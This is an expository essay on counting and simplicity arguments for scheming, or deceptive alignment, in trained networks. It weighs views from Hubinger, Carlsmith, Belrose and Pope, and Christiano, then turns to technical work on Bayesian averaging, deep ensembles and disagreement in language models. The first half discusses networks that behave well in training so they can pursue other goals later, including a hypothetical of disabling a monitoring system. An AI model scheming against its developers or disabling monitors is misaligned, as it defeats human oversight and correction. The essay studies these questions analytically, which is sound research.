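The argument usually concerns scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well in training only so it can pursue another goal later. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes a simpler related argument, called a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and nobody has a strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. The argument from the most probable goal-program adds a weight for each program and a rule for how training picks one.

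### Why scheming programs might have more weight

Evan Hubinger gave a compact model of the argument in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by the researcher Michael Cohen about learning to imitate people safely. Hubinger imagines two agents that choose actions in the same way:

M(x) = the action a with the highest expected value of Σ U(sᵢ),

where x is the agent's input, the sᵢ are the states of the world that follow the action, and U gives each state a value. One agent is aligned, meaning that its U matches what the developers want. The other is deceptive and has some different U. Since the rest of the code is the same,

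K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive),

where K is the length of the shortest program. Hubinger argues that almost any U_deceptive leads to good results in training, because the agent will behave well for as long as that helps it later. An agent that behaves well without deception needs a U that contains everything the developers want, which probably takes many more bits. If U_aligned takes 400 bits and U_deceptive takes 100, the deceptive program starts with 2^300 times the weight of the aligned one. Both fit the training data equally well, so the deceptive program keeps this advantage in the posterior.

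In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger presents the idea as a count, using an analogy from the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has exactly God's values, and there is only one such set of values. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about obeying the Bible, and there are a few ways to do that. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears punishment, so his long-run goals could be anything. There are far more possible Pascals than Luthers or Christs, so it takes fewer bits to pick out a Pascal.

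The talk assumes that training has become so varied that a network can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. This rules out networks like the CoinRun players, which never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

Hubinger also considers a preference for fast programs, which would count against a deceptive agent because it has to work out, each time it runs, that good behaviour now will serve its goal later. But he expects developers to favour networks that use more computation, because these perform better. In one experiment on translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

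His best guess is that gradient descent produces deceptive networks by default, but he doesn't know how many bits it favours them by. If it favours them by ten bits, deceptive programs have about a thousand times the weight of aligned ones, and he thinks a modest change to training might close the gap. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on scheming in 2023, distinguishes two counting arguments. In the strict one, a network that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can earn one with a very wide range of goals. There are therefore more possible schemers, and other things equal, training should select one. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. Since there seem to be many ways for a network to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, scheming deserves substantial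 weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. The hazy version supports a probability rather than the flat prediction in step 4. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed AIs that are capable of it and are trained by ordinary methods.

### How much a shorter goal is worth

Premise 1 depends on what "simple" means. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, separates several meanings that people often confuse. One is code length, the measure in Hubinger's talk. Another is the number of parameters, such as weights, that the network uses for the algorithm. People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it has a high prior probability. In that sense, premise 1 is true by definition, and it gives no reason to think that goals with short names are likely.

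Under a theorem called the Levin bound, as Carlsmith reports it, the chance that random weights compute a function f is at most 2^-K(f) times a constant that doesn't depend on f, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. He suspects that the theorem has little content, because a similar bound seems to hold for any distribution over weights. Whatever a distribution makes likely has a short description once the description can refer to that distribution. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a function with a short program could still be very unlikely. Carlsmith is more impressed by experiments in which random networks compute simple functions more often than complicated ones.

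Suppose training does favour simple algorithms. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a scheming goal could save in a network with a trillion of them. If the network uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer can't save even those, because it needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest network. It can save only on the extra parameters that turn a concept the network already has into its goal.

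We can picture this as a pointer to an entry in a list of concepts. Pointing to entry 15 takes about 4 bits, and pointing to entry 125,355 takes about 17. Many goals can motivate scheming, so a schemer could use the one with the shortest pointer. If the list has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit pointer can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. The extra reasoning that scheming needs might require more parameters than that.

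Under premise 1, whether 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simpler algorithms free up parameters for other work that earns reward. In that case, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion makes almost no difference. But under Solomonoff's prior, being 50 bits shorter multiplies a program's weight by about 10^15, however long the program is.

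The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning in the discussion under Cohen's post. He wouldn't be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the intended one took 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one. If so, he argued, about 2^100 treacherous models would be simpler than the intended one, because adding useless bits to the shortest treacherous program would produce that many variants.

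Cohen guessed the opposite, because a treacherous model has to work out the correct answer and also decide when to give a wrong one, so the part that works out the answer should be shorter on its own. Christiano replied that a part can take more bits to write down than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a much longer program and then run it. Neither had a calculation showing which is shorter, so even someone who accepts premise 1 may doubt premise 2.

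### Counting functions and counting programs

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack premise 2 with a parody. Networks that generalise have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so training should nearly always produce an overfitted network, but in practice it rarely does.

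Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. The network learned to add correctly, although the share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate.

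Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment with poisoned solutions, which fit only the training data. These scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while solutions from ordinary training scored 98.5%. Bad solutions therefore exist close to the ones ordinary training produces, but ordinary training doesn't lead to them.

They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are divided into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a probability of one half. Counting functions gives each function the same probability, but training plainly doesn't treat all functions equally.

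Hubinger replied that a valid count covers programs, and that the parody is wrong to count each function only once. Suppose the data are 100 points on a straight line. A huge number of programs compute that line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other bits that do nothing. In the parody, all of these count as one way to learn the line, compared with many ways to memorise the points.

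Counting this way changes the result, because programs that generalise far outnumber those that don't. If the programs are all strings of 2,000 bits and a program for the line takes 50 bits, the other 1,950 are free, so 2^1950 strings compute the line. If memorising the points takes another 1,000 bits, only 950 remain to determine the answers elsewhere, and all the memorising programs together number 2^950. A program could also use the line for the training points and do something else on new ones. If the rule for telling the two apart takes 20 more bits, all such programs together have about a millionth of the line's weight.

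For scheming, Hubinger's count gives the opposite result because he thinks a schemer needs few extra bits. A schemer also behaves differently in training and in use, but it can work out the difference from knowledge of the world that every capable network needs anyway. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this with two strings, "The goal is" and the longer "The goal is helpfulness". If any goal will do, the shorter string is enough, because whatever bits happen to follow it can specify one. The argument that there are many possible goals is then the same as the argument that a random goal takes few bits to specify.

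The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether networks contain anything like a separate part that stores a goal. Belrose and Pope expect training to produce many habits suited to particular situations, because a planner that can pursue any goal requires a lot of resources and most of its flexibility goes unused. They add that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on subtle evidence that training is over. They put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

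Another commenter on the essay points out that the CoinRun networks learned to go for the coin when the researchers moved it in only a couple of percent of the training levels. Countless strange goals would also have matched those levels, but training didn't find them. Byrnes answers that the CoinRun networks were far too simple to scheme. If a network can scheme, every long-term goal fits the training data, however varied the data are. He accepts that counting arguments provide almost no evidence of danger if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

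Hubinger and Belrose agreed that counting functions directly gives wrong answers about networks. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over a real network's parameters, but that people don't yet understand them well enough. Belrose objected that training adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, and doesn't search over programs of different lengths. She suggested using the Gaussian process that approximates a wide network's prior, and said she had never seen a counting argument for scheming based on it. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a property like deception. Premise 2 therefore still lacks a calculation for trained networks.

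### The top program and the heaviest class

Even if everyone agreed on the posterior, "the most probable goal" could mean two things. It could be the goal of the most probable program, or the goal whose programs have the most weight in total. Suppose the posterior after training looks like this:

| Goal | Programs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 900 | 0.1% | 90% |

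The top program has goal A and 100 times the weight of any rival, so under Solomonoff's prior it is about 6.6 bits shorter than each B-program. But the B-programs together have nine times the total weight of the A-programs. Both hold for the same posterior, so premise 2 can favour B while premise 3 selects A.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* first counts all the members of each class, then compares only the simplest member of each, which Hubinger considers a good approximation under simplicity priors. This works when a few short programs hold most of a class's weight, but fails when a class has many members of similar length. For example, suppose a 40-bit piece of code is a scheming planner, and any ten bits added to it specify a goal that leads to scheming. Each complete program is 50 bits long and has a weight of 2^-50. There are 1,024 such programs, so their combined weight is 2^-40,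 about a thousand times the weight of any one of them.

Programs that differ only in the useless bits in Hubinger's reply compute the same thing, so adding their weights gives the full weight of one algorithm. The 1,024 schemers, however, pursue different goals. Adding their weights gives the weight of scheming in general, but doesn't make any one of their goals likely.

### Which program training returns

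In the discussion under Cohen's post, Hubinger wrote that the top hypothesis is a better model of SGD than the full posterior. SGD is a local search, he argued, so a developer only sees the well-behaved model that is easiest to find. He concluded that realizability, which is enough for Solomonoff's theorem, is not enough here, because a correct program with positive weight doesn't help when a deceptive one fits the same data and has more weight.

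On this reading, every training run in the example with 900 B-programs produces a network with goal A, even though A has only 10% of the weight. Evidence from repeated runs counts against such uniformity, at least for functions. The parity task also shows that the easiest program to find may not be the one with the highest posterior.

Carlsmith finds another consequence of strong selection for the simplest program hard to believe. If "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a network that knows a lot about the world, training should tend to produce schemers that want to maximise hydrogen, even if the training was all about gold coins. Most people who worry about scheming expect goals with some connection to training, such as collecting gold things forever. If training creates that connection by making its own subject matter simpler to pursue, it should also make the developers'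 intended goal simpler.

Such selection may also undermine a network's reason to scheme. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a network can't protect its present goal by performing well. In a discussion Carlsmith reports, Hubinger answers that a network should perform well in case training favours it. Carlsmith replies that a network that can tell its goal isn't the simplest has little reason to expect training to favour it.

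If training instead samples one network from the posterior, nine runs out of ten produce a network with goal B. Carlsmith interprets Hubinger's talk roughly this way, with SGD choosing each model with probability proportional to its simplicity. The argument then depends on the total weight of each class, and step 4 becomes "the network has a 90% chance of pursuing B". A single run still produces a network with either A or B, and the 90% is the expected frequency of B over many runs.

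The result is sensitive to small departures from an exact draw. Suppose training picks each program in proportion to the square of its posterior weight, which favours heavy programs somewhat more. Program A then has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and the 900 B-programs have a combined weight of 900 × 0.001² = 0.0009, so training returns A about 92% of the time. Evidence that training roughly follows the posterior, even to within a factor of ten for common functions, is therefore not enough to show whether training is more likely to return one heavy program or one of hundreds of light ones.

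If the result depends on the path training takes, neither the most probable program nor the total weights determine it. For example, all 900 B-programs might lie where gradient descent rarely goes. Carlsmith points out that many arguments about scheming compare the final properties of different kinds of network, such as simplicity or speed. These arguments leave out how training would reach each kind.

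Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where path dependence is strong. Early in training, a network has rough stand-ins for what the developers want. Once it also understands the training process, a small change could turn one of these stand-ins into a long-term goal. The network would then have a reason to use everything it knows about the developers' wishes, and its performance would jump. Making the network care about those wishes directly would take many small corrections, each bringing less improvement than the last. Gradient descent might therefore take the route to deception. This argument depends on how long and steep each route is, which can't be determined from posterior weights. When he gave the talk, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possibilities plausible.

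### What a mixture of goal-programs would do

A system that used the whole mixture would favour B only where the B-programs output the same action, even though B has 90% of the weight. Suppose program A outputs action a in a new situation. If all 900 B-programs output action b, the mixture gives b a probability of 0.9. But if they divide evenly among 100 other actions, each of these gets only 0.009, and a becomes the most probable action with 0.1. If half the B-programs output a, then a gets 0.55.

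A mixture can follow a plan that none of its programs would choose. Suppose three goal-programs have equal weight, and a company has enough money for two of three projects. The first program would fund projects 1 and 2, the second would fund 2 and 3, and the third would fund 1 and 3. Each project is therefore funded by programs with two thirds of the weight. A system that decides on each project separately and always takes the more probable option will start all three, and the company will run out of money.

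Choosing actions at random can have a similar effect. Suppose a corridor has a coin ten steps to the left and a gem ten steps to the right, with half the weight on programs that walk to the coin and half on programs that walk to the gem. Any of these programs would reach its target in ten steps. If the system instead chooses every step at random using the original weights, the chance that its first ten steps all go in the same direction is 1 in 512.

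The system behaves differently if it treats its own steps as data. After one step to the left, the programs that walk to the gem no longer fit the data, so the system continues to the coin. On average over many runs, picking one action at a time and updating after each gives the same behaviour as drawing one program at the start and following it throughout, because the mixture averages its programs' probabilities for whole sequences. The mixture can therefore end up pursuing a single goal, chosen by chance at the start.

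### A hypothesis with 5% of the weight

Let m be the probability that a harmful hypothesis gives to some action, and q the probability that the rest of the mixture gives to it. If the harmful hypothesis has weight ε, the mixture's probability is

(1 − ε)·q + ε·m.

The probability that the mixture gives the action differs from q by ε·(m − q), which is at most ε in either direction. The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* uses this limit in a proposal for safe prediction. With ε at 0.05, q at 0.02 and m at 1, the mixture gives the action a probability of 0.069. But if training selects the harmful hypothesis and discards the others, the network takes the action with certainty.

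A posterior draw selects this hypothesis in 5% of runs. If a developer makes millions of copies of a network that drew it, they could all fail in the same way, because they all contain the same hypothesis. Selecting the most probable hypothesis avoids this one if a heavier hypothesis fits the data. But 5% may be enough to make it the most probable if the other 95% is split among many small hypotheses, as with program A in the earlier example.

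A small shift in the mixture isn't always safe, though. If the rest of the mixture is almost evenly divided between two actions, a 5% shift can change which is more probable. And if a system takes a disastrous action with probability 0.05 on each of 100 independent occasions, it has an over 99% chance of doing so at least once, and updating the weights after a wrong prediction helps only if people survive the mistake.

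### From a goal to behaviour in new situations

Even if someone knew which goal-program a network contained, step 4 would still require that the goal determine what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. Belrose and Pope give an example where it doesn't. A hospital system uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each plan with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits. But if it searches through more and more plans, it will probably find some that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

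Such a system would not pursue fewer lawsuits by, say, blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an especially good score. The example weakens the inference from an internal objective to competent scheming. The system would still harm patients, however, because those who need surgery would not get it.

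Belrose and Pope go further and treat goals as descriptions that people give to patterns of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection can't favour one aim over the other while nearly all the dots are flies. They think the frog has no precise inner goal that would decide between the two, and that what matters is whether it behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

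That works for a frog in its usual pond, but the two descriptions imply different behaviour under distribution shift. The CoinRun networks ignored the moved coin, whether or not they had a goal in any deeper sense. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

A forecaster can avoid part of this dispute by grouping programs by what they would do in the new situation instead of by goal. Suppose 600 of the 900 B-programs would disable a monitoring system, while the other 300 and program A would leave it alone. Under a posterior draw, the chance that the network disables it is 60%, even though goal B has a 90% chance. If training returns the most probable program, A, the chance is zero. This grouping doesn't require a theory of goals, but the forecaster must know how each program behaves on inputs that weren't in the training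 data.

### Which claims survive

The answers below assume that someone can calculate the posterior weights, which nobody can yet do for goals in a real network.

| Claim | If training returns the top program | If training returns a posterior draw | If the result depends on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight ranks the goals | True of the posterior, but the top program may have a low-ranked goal | True, and the ranking predicts how often each goal appears | True of the posterior, but training may rarely reach the heaviest class |
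| One goal will win | Yes, the goal of the single heaviest program | Only if one goal has nearly all the weight | Only if nearly every path leads to it |
| The goal predicts behaviour under distribution shift | Only if the forecaster knows how the top program acts on the new inputs | Only where the programs with that goal act alike | Only where the programs that training reaches with that goal act alike |
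| Each goal has a probability across training runs | One for the top program's goal and zero for all others | The total weight of the programs with that goal | The frequency over repeated runs, which the posterior doesn't determine |

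## Whether ensembles and Bayesian deep learning bring the average back

A developer who can't tell which hypothesis training will return can train several networks and average their predictions. If the networks are a fair sample from the posterior, the result approximates Bayesian model averaging, which for networks means

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | data) dw.

Here w is a setting of all the weights, p(w | data) is its posterior density, and p(y | x, w) is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to answer y for input x. This is the mixture's prediction, with an integral in place of a sum because weights are continuous. Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods average over a limited set of networks or over a simpler distribution.

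### Choosing the networks to average

The simplest method is the deep ensemble. A developer trains perhaps five or fifty networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, then averages their predictions equally. Training and running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training and running one.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) aims to draw networks from the posterior itself. It treats a network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But each step of the simulation requires computing the slope of the loss on the entire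 training set.

Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo takes less computation because it estimates the slope from small batches of data. It adds random noise to each step, as Langevin dynamics does, and usually leaves out the accept-or-reject rule, so the distribution it converges to only roughly matches the posterior.

Variational methods approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjust it to match the posterior as closely as possible. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around a trained network's weights, making it wide in the directions where the loss rises slowly. Both usually cover only the region around one solution. Some variational methods need very little computation. *Flowing with Confidence* (De Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026), for example, tracks the spread of such a distribution through a generative network in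 a single pass. Its score measures the uncertainty in one network's output, rather than how much outputs would vary across separately trained networks.

### The dispute over whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that deep ensembles, which researchers long treated as a rival to Bayesian methods, are one of the better ways to carry out Bayesian averaging. On their account, ordinary training is already a crude approximation to that averaging, because it replaces the whole posterior with a single point. This would do little harm if the posterior had one sharp peak, but many different settings of a modern network's weights usually fit the data well, so using a few more points should help.

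They add that the goal is an accurate average prediction, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function are redundant in the average. Settings from one basin (a connected region of low loss) tend to make similar predictions. Separate training runs end in different basins, and their predictions vary more. Ten separately trained networks can therefore give a better estimate of the average than ten samples from around one network.

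Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small curve-fitting problem where 200 HMC chains closely approximated the true average. An ensemble of 50 networks came nearer to that average than a variational method, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly reduced its distance from the true average, while drawing more samples from the variational distribution hardly helped. Their MultiSWAG method combines the two ideas by fitting a bell curve around each member of an ensemble and sampling from all the curves. It did much better than a plain ensemble on heavily blurred images.

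A plain ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior, however many members it has, because training takes each member to a local peak of the posterior and the members never spread out around these peaks. McAfee and Barnes (2025) explain this in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, citing *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) and *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023).

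For example, suppose the posterior for a single weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent takes every ensemble member to 0, so a thousand members give no more information about the curve's width than one does. Or suppose two basins hold 90% and 10% of the posterior probability, and a random start is equally likely to lead to either. As the ensemble grows, the share of members in each basin approaches half.

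As an ensemble grows, it approaches an average over training runs. If training returned exact draws from the posterior, this average would equal the posterior average. Mingard and colleagues compared a million training runs with a posterior, and their results suggest that the two averages can be close for images like the training images. In the networks of Das and colleagues, accuracy depended on the size of the starting weights, which shows that the two averages can also be far apart.

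Wild and colleagues describe ensembles and variational methods within one theory, as ways of optimising a distribution over weights instead of a single setting. From this theory they derive ensembles whose members interact, and prove that these converge to a well-defined optimum. But McAfee and Barnes note that neither these ensembles nor those of D'Angelo and Fortuin beat naive ones in practice. This may be because large networks have so many local peaks that separate training runs already produce plenty of variety.

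### What any ensemble guarantees

An ensemble has one guarantee that doesn't depend on whether it matches the posterior. The log loss, −ln p, is a convex function of the probability p, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average prediction is therefore never more than the average of the members' losses:

−ln(average of p₁, …, p_M) ≤ average of (−ln p₁, …, −ln p_M).

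Suppose one member of an ensemble gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with an average of 1.204. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to get 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. This is better than picking a member at random, but much worse than using the better member.

The inequality holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training. McAfee and Barnes also use a version for the Brier score, a measure of squared error, in which the ensemble's gain over its members' average score equals the variance of their predictions. In the example, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82, and the ensemble's is 0.5, so the gain is 0.32. The two probabilities for each answer lie 0.4 from their mean, so the variance is 0.16 per answer and 0.32 in total.

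The gain thus measures how much the members disagree. If every member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, so does the ensemble, and Jensen's inequality becomes an equality. In practice, ensembles often beat even their best member, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

### Sampling at full scale

Most approximations of the average had never been compared with the average itself on networks of practical size. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to make that comparison. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, using a 20-layer network and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sampled network took 70,248 steps, and every step used all the images. After discarding the first 50 networks from each of three chains, the researchers had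 720 left. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation would have gone through the data more than 60 million times.

They compared HMC's results with those of methods that need less computation, on ordinary test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images for which a method's top answer matched HMC's. HMC's own agreement figure compares one chain with the other two.

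| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

On ordinary images, averaging clearly improved on a single network, and the ensemble matched HMC's answers more often than the variational method did. This supports Wilson and Izmailov. But the ensemble's top answer differed from HMC's on about one image in twelve.

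The samples also showed how an average can be well calibrated when its members aren't. For some images, the chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the correct class a probability near one and networks that gave it one near zero. Each network's prediction was overconfident, but the average of their predictions was suitably uncertain.

Nobody can be certain that the chains found the whole posterior. Their predictions were very similar, but some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains, and the samples would not reveal a region that no chain entered.

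### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that the Bayesian average predicted poorly and that a distorted version did better. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Setting T to 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and lowering it makes the posterior sharper, or "cold". If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another, then at T = 0.1 it becomes 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable setting, so cooling the posterior moves the average back towards a single network.

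The finding was awkward because the ordinary posterior gives the best predictions on average if its assumptions are correct, so researchers tried to find which assumption was wrong. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) blamed priors that overstate the noise in the labels. The labels in standard image collections are high quality, and labelling the same pictures again would add little information. With such a prior, a model learns too little from each label, and cooling makes it learn more.

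Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored ones. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. In their own experiment on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They add that some cooling may be reasonable with augmentation, since the altered copies carry extra information that the formula for the posterior doesn't count.

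*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows more generally that wrong assumptions lead to the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data too loosely. The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different combination of prior and likelihood. Adlam and colleagues had found no such equivalence for classification when only the prior changes. The cold posterior effect is therefore weak evidence against averaging itself. It does show that an average over networks can do worse than a single network if its prior or likelihood is badly chosen, as happened in the early results at T = 1.

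### When the average does worse than one network

In the last column of the table, the most faithful average had about the same accuracy on corrupted images as one ordinary network, and lower accuracy than every approximation that took less compute. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) examined why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC average was right 44% of the time, and one network trained in the usual way was right 69% of the time. On ordinary images, the average was more accurate than the single network by over five percentage points.

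Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights that multiply it never affect the output in training. The data therefore provide no evidence about those weights. Their posterior is the same as their prior, so each network in the average has random weights there. If noise lights up the corners, these weights add a random amount to each network's calculation. With a typical weight of 1 and 100 lit pixels, that amount is usually about 10.

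In a purely linear model, these random amounts would cancel in the average, since they are as often negative as positive. But a ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so random inputs of typical size 1 produce an average output of about 0.4 instead of zero. The average prediction therefore changes with pixels that were irrelevant throughout training.

Ordinary training avoids the problem because its penalty on large weights pushes unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners. Pixels that are always black are the simplest case. If two pixels always have the same value in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which affects the output as soon as the pixels differ. Any fixed linear relation between inputs has this effect.

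On foggy or brightened digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian averages scored nearly 20 points below a single network. Cooling the posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but hurt with other corruptions. A new prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs don't vary worked better.

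That remedy shows how much depends on the prior. A bell-curve prior over weights doesn't favor networks that ignore the corner pixels. A prior over programs probably would favor ignoring them, because a program needs extra code to use those pixels. Ignoring whatever was constant in training isn't always right. It protects a digit reader from noise in the corners, but it would be a poor rule for a system that has to respond to a warning light that never came on during training.

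### The argument for sampling in 2026

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling has since become fast enough to replace the usual approximations. Recent methods train several networks, as for a deep ensemble, and then start a sampling chain from each. Because the chains start from good points, the sampling takes about as long as the training did. On a small engineering dataset, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples, and the ensemble took longer to train.

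They collect results for larger networks too:

| Network | Ordinary method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million weights | 90% accuracy (ensemble) | 91% accuracy |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights | 77% accuracy (ensemble) | 77% accuracy, with better probabilities |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million weights | Log loss 0.56 (averaged weights) | Log loss 0.31 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion weights sampled | Unfamiliar-text detection score 0.80 (one network) | Score 0.95, but a higher loss on English |

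The gains are mostly in the quality of the probabilities, with little change in which answer ranks first. Sommer and Rügamer chose the results to illustrate a position, and the results still come from small networks or small parts of larger ones. They accept that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most people and that its benefits for open-ended writing are unclear.

Prediction is a larger obstacle than training. Averaging over the samples means running every stored network on each new input, which can take up to 1,000 times as long as running one, even when ten processors share the work. Sommer and Rügamer want researchers to compress the samples into a smaller, more informative set. They also concede that no one can guarantee the chains have converged in networks of this size. They describe deep ensembles as a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases, but a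 good place to start the chains.

### How much disagreement reveals in language models

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree about it. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of language models' error such disagreement reveals. They made 72 comparisons among public models, the largest between two models with 671 billion weights each, and trained a family of small models. The members of some ensembles differed only in their random seeds, while other ensembles combined different releases or designs.

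They first split a model's loss into two parts. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The rest is reducible. They then pooled the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, and called the difference between the average member's loss and the pool's loss the spread. With this kind of pooling, the spread is zero if the members agree, and it equals the loss that the ensemble saves. So

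reducible loss of an average member = spread + reducible loss of the ensemble.

The spread among the ensemble's members is only the part of the error that their disagreement reveals. It doesn't show the ensemble's own reducible loss, which includes error from whatever no network of that size can represent and from any other mistakes the members share.

Eight Pythia models, each with about 405 million weights, had an average loss of 0.588 per byte of recent web text. Pooling their predictions lowered the loss to 0.562, a reduction of 0.026, or 0.030 after correcting for the small number of models. If the unavoidable loss is 0.334, the average model's reducible loss is 0.254, and the corrected reduction is about 12% of that. Across all the ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds, this figure was between 5% and 15%, so at least 85% of the reducible error was common to the members.

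The visible share grows with model size because the invisible loss shrinks faster than the spread. In the Delphi family, a model ten times as large has about 63% of the spread and 47% of the invisible loss, and the visible share rose from 9% at 447 million weights to 14% at 9.7 billion. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion weights gives shares from 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

The estimates depend on the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows. If it were zero, the visible share would fall with size in the public families instead of rising. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a plausible range that excludes such low values, but across that range the figure for a trillion weights in one family still varies from 17% to 42%.

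Disagreement was still the best of three signals of where the larger public models were wrong. The researchers measured how well each signal predicted the size of the gap between a model family and a stronger reference model from one passage to the next. For the largest models tested in each public family, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in that gap. A single model's uncertainty explained 10% to 27%, and a probe of one model's internal activity explained even less.

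Most of the ensembles tested so far had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total number of weights or the same training compute. The fitted curves predict that pairs of models will eventually have a lower loss, but for Pythia only somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights per member. On chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs, the members' predictions differed more, and many ensembles already had a lower loss than the single model.

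Developers can save money by training one model part of the way and then splitting the run into several branches, which see the remaining data in different orders. But the branches end up much more alike than separate runs. In the researchers' small models, the share of the spread lost was roughly

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

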